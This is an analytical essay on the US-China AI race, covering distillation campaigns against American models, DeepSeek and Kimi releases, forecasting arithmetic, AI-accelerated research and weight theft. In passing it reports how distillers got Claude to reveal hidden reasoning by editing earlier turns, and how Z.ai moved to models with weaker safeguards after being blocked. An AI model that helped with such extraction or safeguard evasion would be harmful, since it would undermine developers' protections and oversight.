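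Attributing a percentage of a model's gains to distillation would be misleading, because distillation and a developer's own training depend on each other. Suppose the developer's own training alone would raise a model's score by 10 points, distillation alone by 2, and the two together by 18, because a strong model learns more from its teacher. Removing distillation would reduce the gain by 8 points, and removing the developer's own training would reduce it by 16. Those reductions add up to 24 points, more than the whole 18-point gain, so they can't be shares of it.

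DeepSeek's researchers implied that their company would be three to six months further behind without distillation. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that is 3.5 to 7 points. SCSP puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163. If Moonshot benefited from distillation as much as DeepSeek did, that 5-point gap would roughly double without it. Losing rented Nvidia chips and American research assistants as well would widen the gap further.

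### What happened when American companies tightened their defences

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious users, and it tries to trace networks of accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

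Some of these defenses have worked. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up because of the model's safeguards. But its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose protections they judged weaker. Similarly, when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

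These cases suggest that when one company defends its models against distillation, distillers mostly switch to its rivals' models, unless those have similar defences. But the rivals' models may be less useful to distil. On Surge AI's test of engineering judgement, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored about as well as Google's and Meta's models and far below Anthropic's. Distilling Google's or Meta's models would probably do little to improve Moonshot's models at that skill, though it could still help with others.

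The effect on release dates is less clear. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work, but did not say by how much. The safeguards also contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But The Business Times reports that the model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and a model that size could easily be late for ordinary engineering reasons.

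The safeguards may do more to raise costs than to stop progress. The Business Times says they threaten China's ability to build competitive models much more cheaply than American companies can. A developer that can't collect worked solutions from Claude can have its own models attempt the problems many times and keep the successful attempts, but that takes compute.

### What distillation cannot supply

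Distillation still needs a capable student model and the chips to train it. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in overseas data centres were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Anthropic points out that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips, so chip controls and defences against distillation reinforce each other.

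By a rough calculation, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to only about 1% of the data a leading model learns from before post-training, which leaves much for the developer to do. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the total would be about 300 billion, compared with tens of trillions for leading models. That 1% could still be important, because Anthropic's own experiments found large gains in reasoning, coding and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. The gains also spread to subjects that the exchanges barely covered.

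A lab behind the frontier also can't distil a model it can't access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full edition of its September report, mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, the company's two most capable. The campaigns it describes mostly targeted the less capable Opus models.

Distillation also can't give a model an ability that its teacher lacks. If AGI requires something that no current model can do, such as learning continuously on the job, distilling American models won't provide it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

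A student model could still surpass its teacher. A developer can improve a distilled model through practice and can train it on the outputs of several teachers. The US agencies say that Chinese companies try to copy the best features of each American model. A student that learned programming from one company's model and mathematics from another's could beat both on average without being the best at either subject.

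### Three futures

A simple model shows why a follower might stay a steady distance behind. Measure capability in months of progress at today's American pace, so that American models gain one unit a month. Suppose Chinese developers would gain half a unit a month on their own, and that copying of all kinds closes 10% of the remaining gap each month. The gap stops changing when copying makes up exactly what China would otherwise lose:

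1 − 0.5 = 0.1 × gap, so gap = 5 months

If the gap were eight months, copying would recover 0.8 units a month and the gap would shrink. At three months it would recover only 0.3, and the gap would grow. The inputs here are invented to give a result in the range that evaluators have measured, but they make it possible to compare different futures:

| Future | American pace | Chinese pace without copying | Gap closed by copying each month | Where the gap settles |
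|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 5 months |
| Defences halve copying | 1 | 0.5 | 5% | 10 months |
| American companies keep new models private for 6 months | 1 | 0.5 | 10% of the gap to public models | 11 months |
| AI research tools double the American pace | 2 | 0.5 | 10% | 7.5 months |
| AI research tools double both paces | 2 | 1 | 10% | 5 months |
| The American frontier slows | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10% | under 2 months |
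| Chinese research speeds up | 1 | 1.1 | 10% | China overtakes after about 18 months |

**The gap holds.** It has done so since 2023, apart from some large swings, and Chinese developers have adapted quickly to new American releases. When Anthropic launched a model during one of MiniMax's campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. For the gap to hold, Chinese developers need continued access to strong American models and enough compute to use what they learn. Both became harder to get in late 2026. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, while Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

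**The gap widens.** If American companies kept each new model private for six months, the true gap in this example would grow from 5 months to 11, but outsiders would still see Chinese models 5 months behind the public frontier. A forum thread, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, made a similar argument about Kimi K2.6. The apparent gap was under two months, but one estimate put the true gap at about six because Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview in February. Companies have a good reason not to withhold models for long, since sales help pay for their compute.

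Automated research could widen the gap even without secrecy. If it doubled only the American pace, the gap in capability would triple from 5 units to 15. The gap in time would grow less, from 5 months to 7.5, because American models would cover each unit in half the time. Chinese developers can also use AI for research, including American AI. If both paces doubled, the gap would stay at 5 months.

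Even a constant gap in months can mean a large difference in ability. scaling01 estimates that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader five months ahead can handle tasks 2.4 times as long as the follower can, and a leader 11 months ahead can handle tasks 6.7 times as long.

A slowdown in American progress would help China close the gap only if Chinese progress slowed less. That could happen if American companies ran short of money or electricity, or deliberately slowed down. If AI research became harder for everyone, Chinese progress would slow too. A doubling time of four months is no sign of a slowdown so far.

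Copying can bring China close in any of these cases, but it can't produce a lead, because there is less to copy as the gap shrinks and nothing once it closes. To overtake, Chinese developers would have to make faster progress on their own than American developers do. Yao cited electric cars as a precedent. In AI, the recent Chinese advances that might qualify are mostly gains in efficiency, such as the new design of Z.ai's GLM-5.4. These gains matter more to a country with few chips, but they haven't yet put a Chinese model ahead overall.

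A lead from a Chinese breakthrough might also be hard to keep, because American companies could apply any published method with far more compute. To stay ahead for long, China would probably have to keep the method secret or find one that doesn't work much better with more chips. But even a lead of a few months would be enough for China to reach AGI first if AGI arrived in that time.

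## How did DeepSeek's releases change the estimates?

DeepSeek's R1 model convinced many people in January 2025 that China was closer to the American frontier than they had thought. But no forecasting platform or expert survey appears to have asked which country would reach AGI first both before and after the release, so nobody can say how much the estimates changed. The few before-and-after numbers are about leaderboards or the gap between American and Chinese models at the time. Other claims of a shift are based on commentary and share prices.

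### From V3 to V4.1

The most important releases, with dates from DeepSeek (2025), are:

| Date | Model | Description |
|---|---|---|
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | general language model |
| January 20, 2025 | R1 | reasoning model based on V3 |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | at "GPT-5 level", according to DeepSeek |
| April 24, 2026 | V4 preview | two sizes, Pro and Flash |
| August 13, 2026 | V4 Pro | full release |
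| September 10, 2026 | V4.1-Flash | smaller, faster model |
| October 17, 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | update |

R1 is V3's base model with extra training in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental version that was trained on problems with checkable answers and rewarded only when its final answer was right. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several more training stages before releasing R1.

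### What the $5.6 million covered

Much of the shock came from how little DeepSeek said it had spent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation:

- V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips.
- Training it to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000.
- At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million.

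That is about eight weeks of computing on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. The figure doesn't include salaries or the price of the chips, which would have been about $61 million at $30,000 each. DeepSeek says the figure also excludes earlier research and the experiments that tested the model's design.

R1's extra training cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that estimates for the whole V3 project run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The $5.6 million figure for V3 is a plausible cost for one training run, but comparing it with an American company's total spending is misleading.

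DeepSeek has since needed far more money. It has raised 105.5 billion yuan from investors led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* (November 2026). At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $15 billion, or 2,700 times the published cost of training V3.

### Forecasts from before and after R1

The best record from the time is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024), a question on whether a Chinese model would reach Chatbot Arena's top three. The crowd's forecast rose from 24% to 30% over a period that included V3's release. R1 settled the question three days after its own release, so there is no later forecast to compare.

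A small play-money market, *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance*, does have prices from before and after R1. They fell from 20% on January 8, 2025, to 2% on January 31. To resolve "yes", a Chinese developer had to match OpenAI's o3 on any one of six tests by February. R1 was well behind on the four for which Guo and colleagues give scores:

| Test | o3, announced December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
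|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 2,727 | 2,029 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 96.7% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.7% | 71.5% |

The price probably fell because the deadline was two days away, not because R1 made traders more pessimistic about China. But OpenAI had announced much stronger scores a month before R1 appeared.

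Other platforms had hardly considered Chinese developers. In December 2024, Good Judgment Open asked which organisation would lead Chatbot Arena the following November, and named five American companies as possible answers. Polymarket's contract for the top model of January 2025 didn't list a Chinese developer either, and the "other" option stood at 2% on January 3, according to Mousterou (2025). Metaculus didn't open its question about which company will develop AGI first until August 2025, too late to record a change.

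Kai-Fu Lee gave the clearest numbers of any named expert. In March 2025, he said he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind "in everything", but now put the gap at about three months in some core technologies. The Kathmandu Post (2025) reports that he thought DeepSeek had shown China was ahead in areas such as infrastructure software. Lee runs a Chinese AI company, 01.AI, so he had an interest in the gap appearing smaller.

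Eric Schmidt's change of mind is less clearly due to R1. In May 2024 he put the American lead at two to three years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. In January 2025 he called DeepSeek a "turning point", and Telecom Live's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt may have got America-China AI arms race* presented DeepSeek as the reason he changed his mind. But he had apparently dropped the estimate already. In an interview that seems to date from late 2024, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong, citing Alibaba's Qwen and another Chinese model without mentioning DeepSeek. In November 2024 he said China seemed to have "been able to assemble enough chips", as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported.

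Two opinion polls show public concern, but they can't be used to measure a change because they asked different questions. Issues & Insights (2025) polled 1,478 American adults from January 29 to 31, 2025, days after R1's release, and found that most feared losing the AI lead. Eighteen months later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, though many weren't sure. Most measurements put the United States ahead, so the Pew result is better evidence of China's reputation than of how advanced its models are.

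Share prices are also hard to interpret. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that investors sold technology stocks in January 2025 because they worried that DeepSeek's cheaper models could threaten leading companies such as Nvidia. An investor could expect developers to need fewer Nvidia chips and still be sure that an American company would build AGI first. Part of the reaction was also to old news, since DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December, weeks before the sell-off.

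### Three explanations of R1

Some people concluded from R1 that export controls had failed. Others thought the controls had not yet taken effect, or that R1 merely continued a trend towards cheaper training. These explanations lead to different expectations about what DeepSeek would do next.

DeepSeek took 15 months to follow R1 with V4, though it should have kept up easily if the controls had failed. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes a serious training failure in mid-2025, a difficult move from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, and the loss of senior researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and other companies. DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, but ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger. CAISI later judged V4 Pro to be roughly equal to GPT-5, a level DeepSeek had claimed for V3.2 five months earlier.

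The chips used for R1 are consistent with the idea that the controls had not yet taken effect. Nvidia developed the H800 for the Chinese market and has confirmed that DeepSeek's chips arrived before the American controls took effect, according to The Decoder. By 2026, DeepSeek was clearly short of computing power. It said that "constraints on high-end compute" limited how many customers V4 Pro could serve, and it expected to cut prices once Huawei shipped more systems. People close to the company told the Chinese news site 36Kr that it had also delayed work on image and video generation because it lacked computing power and cash.

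However, export controls explain only part of the delay. In ChinaTalk's view, DeepSeek faced more pressure than other developers to prove that Chinese chips were good enough, while its rivals relied on smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. A company under less pressure might have released a similar model sooner.

V4's links to Huawei got a lot of attention. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported that V4 had "full support" from Huawei chips, and an analyst in Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026) called the adaptation "a big deal". But running a finished model is easier than training one, and the Huawei statement in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* is about running V4. Baptista reports that Huawei also claimed a part in training V4-Flash, the smaller version.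 ChinaTalk concludes that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, so the company still depended on American hardware.

The case for R1 as part of a trend starts with V3's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which makes training much cheaper. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

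*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar calculation with its own formulas and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3 fits the known relationship between model size, data and compute. This makes the reported figure believable, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek was more efficient than its American rivals, because they don't publish comparable figures.

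Later releases also fit the trend. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that V4.1-Flash beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 on several tests, which DeepSeek chose, two months after K3 came out and with a fifth as many parameters. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports the company's claim that its October update was faster still and gave shorter answers. American developers can make similar gains, which helps explain how their lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index could grow during 2025.

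On this evidence, R1 was mostly the work of a very capable team using efficient methods on chips it had bought before the ban. The claim that the controls had failed has the least support. It could still be partly right about enforcement, given reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

V4 was also cheap. V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Anthropic and OpenAI charged around $25 to $30, according to TechRepublic. But low prices from China were no longer a surprise, and 36Kr declared a "post-DeepSeek era".

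### The reaction to Kimi K3

The next big shock came from Moonshot, which announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Two days later, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap and that the gap was now close to "a matter of weeks".

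Fedasiuk's old estimate is almost the same as Lee's pre-R1 estimate of six to nine months. The conventional wisdom in 2026 was that China was six to eight months behind, so R1 had not permanently convinced people that the gap was only three months. Opinion seems to have moved back towards the measured average of about seven months as American companies released better models.

The same thing began to happen after K3, which had slipped to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking by September. But the State of AI Report had predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard, and it counted that prediction as correct because K3 came first in Arena's web-development ranking, though not overall.

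### How far should one release move a forecast?

*Why were we wrong about China and AI*, a 2025 forum post, accused people who worry about AI risk of underestimating China and then refusing to change their views. Several commenters disagreed. One replied that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were impressive but had not advanced "the absolute capabilities frontier". Another thought everyone had expected China to be a fast follower. The poster asked what evidence would change their minds.

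Bayes' rule gives a way to answer. Suppose that before R1 a forecaster gave the United States a 70% chance of reaching AGI first, taking the number from the 2023 blog post *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, and China the other 30%. The forecaster thinks a Chinese model had a 40% chance of reaching Arena's top three within a year if China will be first to AGI, and a 25% chance if the United States will be. These invented likelihoods imply an overall chance of about 30%, the same as the RAND crowd's final forecast:

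0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 25% = 29.5%

When R1 reaches the top three, China's chance of being first to AGI becomes:

(0.3 × 40%) / 29.5% ≈ 41%

R1 was a surprise, but it raises China's chance in this forecast by only 11 percentage points, because a successful fast follower would also produce such models. The forecaster considers R1's success 1.6 times as likely if China will reach AGI first as if it won't. That ratio would have to be 3.5 to raise China's chance to 60%.

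The forecaster should also count disappointing releases:

| Evidence | Likelihood if China will be first | Likelihood if the US will be first | China's chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 reaches the top three | 40% | 25% | 41% |
| V4 arrives late and well behind | 40% | 60% | 31% |
| K3 comes close to the frontier | 60% | 50% | 35% |

K3 moves the forecast less than R1 did because, by July 2026, a strong Chinese model was likely whichever country was going to reach AGI first. Someone who updated on R1 and K3 but ignored V4 would end up at 45% instead of 35%. This mistake is easy to make because a model that beats expectations gets far more news coverage than one that arrives months late.

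## How large would the lead be when AGI arrives?

If AGI arrives at the start of 2028, extending mid-2026 trends gives an American lead of roughly five to 19 months, depending mainly on which American company's pace a forecaster extends. For later dates, the range is much wider and includes a Chinese lead. Evidence from November 2026 suggests that AI is now speeding up American AI research, which would lengthen the lead unless Chinese developers get a similar boost.

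### From today's gap to a future lead

To turn a measured gap into a forecast, a forecaster has to estimate how long each country will take to cover the next stretch of progress. Starting from the follower's current level:

lead at a higher level = lead at the current level + follower's time to get there − leader's time to get there

This explains why the projection that scaling01 published in July 2026 gave a gap of about six months looking backward and about 11 looking forward. American models reached the level of Kimi K3 in early February, 5.3 months before K3 came out. They needed only two more months to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7. The trend line for Chinese models gets there on March 7, 2027, or 7.7 months after K3:

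5.3 + 7.7 − 2 = 11 months

The lag doubles because American models covered that stretch almost four times as fast as Chinese models would if they followed the trend line. The forward-looking figure will be the larger of the two whenever the leader speeds up and the follower doesn't.

The 90% band around the Chinese trend runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, a lag of 8.7 to 14.4 months. scaling01's trend lines for individual companies are more favourable to China. Moonshot's line reaches the level of Mythos Preview on December 23 and Z.ai's on December 31, both a little under nine months after that model's launch.

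Mythos Preview is a demanding target because it was a sudden jump, and a follower's lag is largest just after a jump. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, had about the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Counting from that date shortens every estimate of the lag by two months, to a range of six and a half to nine months.

One result has already come earlier than these dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released six and a half months after Mythos Preview, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in British government tests, though those tests covered only cybersecurity.

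Nobody knows what ECI score would correspond to AGI, so scaling01's lines can't give a date for it. They can give a lead for an assumed date, however. Suppose that American models start from Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in July 2026 and Chinese models from K3's 155.5, and that Chinese models keep gaining 13.8 points a year, which was Moonshot's pace:

| American pace, in points a year | Lead if AGI arrives in January 2028 | Lead if AGI arrives in November 2030 |
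|---|---|---|
| 14.3 (OpenAI's) | 5 months | 7 months |
| 18.1 (Anthropic's without Mythos Preview) | 10 months | 21 months |
| 25 (Anthropic's with Mythos Preview) | 19 months | 47 months |

In the middle row, the gap between the countries grows from 5.5 points to 12 by January 2028, and Chinese developers need 10 months to cover 12 points. The 47 months in the bottom row are hard to believe because that figure extends the effect of one unusual model for more than four years. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year, faster than OpenAI. If China progressed at Z.ai's pace and the United States at OpenAI's, China would take the lead in about three years.

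The forecast depends as much on the choice of index as on the choice of company. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI, the lines never cross. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because it depends less on hand-picked weights and accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. A forecaster who defines AGI by economically valuable work might still prefer an index that gives more weight to such work.

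A Chinese lead by late 2027 now looks less likely than it did in July. The 3% gap that China Daily reported in October fits the view that China is catching up, but by early December K3.1 Pro had fallen well behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

### The chance that China is first

A lead in months becomes a probability once the forecaster adds how uncertain it is. Call the expected American lead L, and let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the two arrival dates. If that difference follows a bell curve, then:

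China's chance of being first = Φ(−L/s)

Φ is the normal distribution function. It gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain point, counted in standard deviations from the middle. These results are an illustration, not a forecast:

| Expected American lead | s = 6 months | s = 12 months | s = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12% | 28% | 39% |
| 12 months | 2% | 16% | 31% |
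| 24 months | under 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

With a lead of seven months, the average gap since 2023, raising s from six to 12 months more than doubles China's chance of reaching AGI first. People who agree on every benchmark can therefore still disagree about the odds if they assume different values of s.

Forecasters can easily choose an s that is far too large. Many are uncertain by years about when AGI will arrive, but most of that uncertainty applies to both countries at once. If AGI requires a new idea that takes a decade to find, both countries will probably be late. If the standard deviation for each country's date is 36 months and the two dates are unrelated, s is about 51 months and China's chance of being first is 45%. With a correlation of 0.95, s falls to about 11 months and China's chance to 27%.

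s should also grow with the time left until AGI. If the lead drifts at random with a standard deviation of six months over one year, it will have a standard deviation of 12 months over four years, because random changes add up with the square root of time. China's chance would then rise from 12% to 28% even if the expected lead stayed at seven months. For comparison, Metaculus's question about companies left China at most 19% in June 2026. With an expected lead of seven months, 19% corresponds to an s of about eight months.

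The formula may overstate China's chances because its bell curve treats surprises in either country's favor as equally likely, whereas a follower that relies on copying can close a gap without ever going ahead. It may also understate them because bell curves make extreme events very rare. A blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, could delay American companies by far more than a few months. The formula also assumes that both countries eventually build AGI, that they apply the same definition, and that neither slows down on purpose.

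### Does AI-assisted research widen the lead?

If AI models do more of the work of building their successors, the country with the best models might increase its lead. Whether that lead grows when measured in months depends on when the other country gets the same help from AI.

Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI at the old pace, and China is seven months further back. American research then doubles in speed, so the first AGI arrives after 12 months. Leaving out copying, the possible leads are:

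| What happens to the Chinese pace | China reaches AGI after | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 31 months | 19 months |
| It rises by half once China reaches today's American level | 23 months | 11 months |
| It doubles once China reaches today's American level | 19 months | 7 months |
| It doubles immediately | 15.5 months | 3.5 months |

In the third case, China repeats the American path seven months later, so the lead stays at seven months, although the gap in capability grows. In the last case, the lead halves because China covers the same remaining distance at twice the speed.

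The best evidence that American research has sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the speedup was 1.9-fold, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

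The size of the effect is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave increases of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public evidence for the effect therefore comes largely from one index.

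That index includes models Anthropic has not released, which strengthen the case for acceleration. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Comparisons of public models could therefore miss part of any widening of the gap between the countries.

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and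 by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, the practice on tasks that follows pretraining. OpenAI's progress on the ECI also shows no matching break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Part of the change in loss could even be measurement error, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

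Some explanations don't involve AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem in early 2026 let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it already had. For Anthropic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024). Nobody attributed that speedup to AI doing research. Anthropic may have made the same jump a year later.

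These explanations have different consequences for China. Chinese developers can copy a single jump from better training methods, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models in January 2025. A lasting acceleration from AI systems doing research would be harder to match, because it takes strong models and a lot of compute to run them. METR had access to the redacted evidence and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is a reason to give its explanation more weight for Anthropic. For OpenAI, gw's account seems at least as good as METR's.

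A calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) helps show why compute would matter more. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute are equally important for finding better algorithms, so the rate of finding them depends on the square root of each. Doubling overall progress through better algorithms alone requires finding them two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour if compute stays fixed. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold boost.

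The same assumption applies to China. With a fifth of America's compute and equally good human researchers, China would improve its algorithms at √(1/5), or 45%, of the American rate. If AI models do nearly all the research, labour also depends on compute. China would then have a fifth of America's compute and a fifth of its labour, so it would progress at 20% of the American rate. Automation could therefore widen the lead even if China's researchers and models were as good as America's.

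The timing would also be bad for China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the crucial period of AI-driven research will come in 2027 and 2028, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is still catching up. A RAND report describes a similar process in the economy, in which the leader earns money from AI, reinvests it in better AI and pulls further ahead.

### What could shrink the lead

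Stealing a model's weights could erase most of the lead in a day, because the thief could run the model without repeating the research or training. "The Free World Must Prevail", a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, argued that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American labs drastically improved their security.

The effect of theft on the lead depends on when it happens. If a Chinese group stole an American company's model three months before the company reached AGI, and then made progress at half the company's pace, it would need six months to finish. The lead would be three months, however far behind China had been before. If the group stole the AGI itself, the lead would be the time between AGI's arrival and the theft, plus the time needed to get the model running. The group would still need enough chips to run many copies, so the two countries might have equally capable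 models but get very different amounts of work out of them.

The possibility of theft also makes a single expected lead misleading. If theft has a 20% chance of cutting the lead to one month, and the lead is otherwise 12 months, the average is just under 10 months, even though the actual lead would never be close to that.

Ideas can spread without theft. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of its progress, and Anthropic said the information it redacted from METR's report could speed up other developers. If a few sentences about training methods are worth redacting, part of the American lead is knowledge that one employee could take with them when they leave.

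Diminishing returns would also help the follower. As the leader uses up the easier ideas, each improvement takes more work, while the follower can still copy the easy ones. Cotra points out that AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to sustain the faster pace. METR found no sign of diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Diminishing returns are therefore more likely to narrow the lead if AGI is several years away.

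### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper of May 14, 2026, gives the largest prominent estimate of the future lead. It describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects "transformative AI" to have arrived.

In the more favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. American companies release much stronger models in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. This scenario depends on Washington tightening the chip controls and curbing distillation.

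In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are "only a few months behind". China makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting them faster, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI across much of the world. Anthropic warns in the introduction that China might overtake America, but in the detailed scenario China stays slightly behind. The American lead in this scenario is about the same as the one evaluators measured in 2026, so the scenario is largely a forecast that the current situation will continue.

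Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario and doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. Figures from Chinese companies allow a rough check. DeepSeek's researchers put their lag without distillation at up to nine months, and losing overseas compute could add about three months to Moonshot's average gap. These add up to about 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. The sum may be too high, because distillation takes compute, so the two losses overlap.

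A 24-month lead would require something more, such as American acceleration that China can't share. Anthropic expects AI-driven research to have this effect, and Cotra's assumptions support the general idea. But Anthropic published its paper before METR's investigation, and the evidence since then covers the speed of American developers, with no comparable measurement for Chinese ones.

The US administration has since adopted only some of the policies, notably the November rule on foreign data centres. But distillation has continued, and the administration has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

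Anthropic would gain commercially from all its main recommendations, including government support for American AI exports, which would help it find customers. It therefore had a reason to present the benefits of those policies as large. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the company can see attempts to copy its models that outsiders can't. But independent figures can support a 12-month lead only with almost no allowance for theft, new workarounds or a Chinese breakthrough.

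## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

China's government doesn't appear to be running a national project to build AGI first, but several leading Chinese AI companies say AGI is their goal. The government's plans focus mostly on getting AI into factories, offices and public services. But in 2026 it mentioned AGI in a five-year plan, restricted foreign travel by top AI staff and planned far more computing power.

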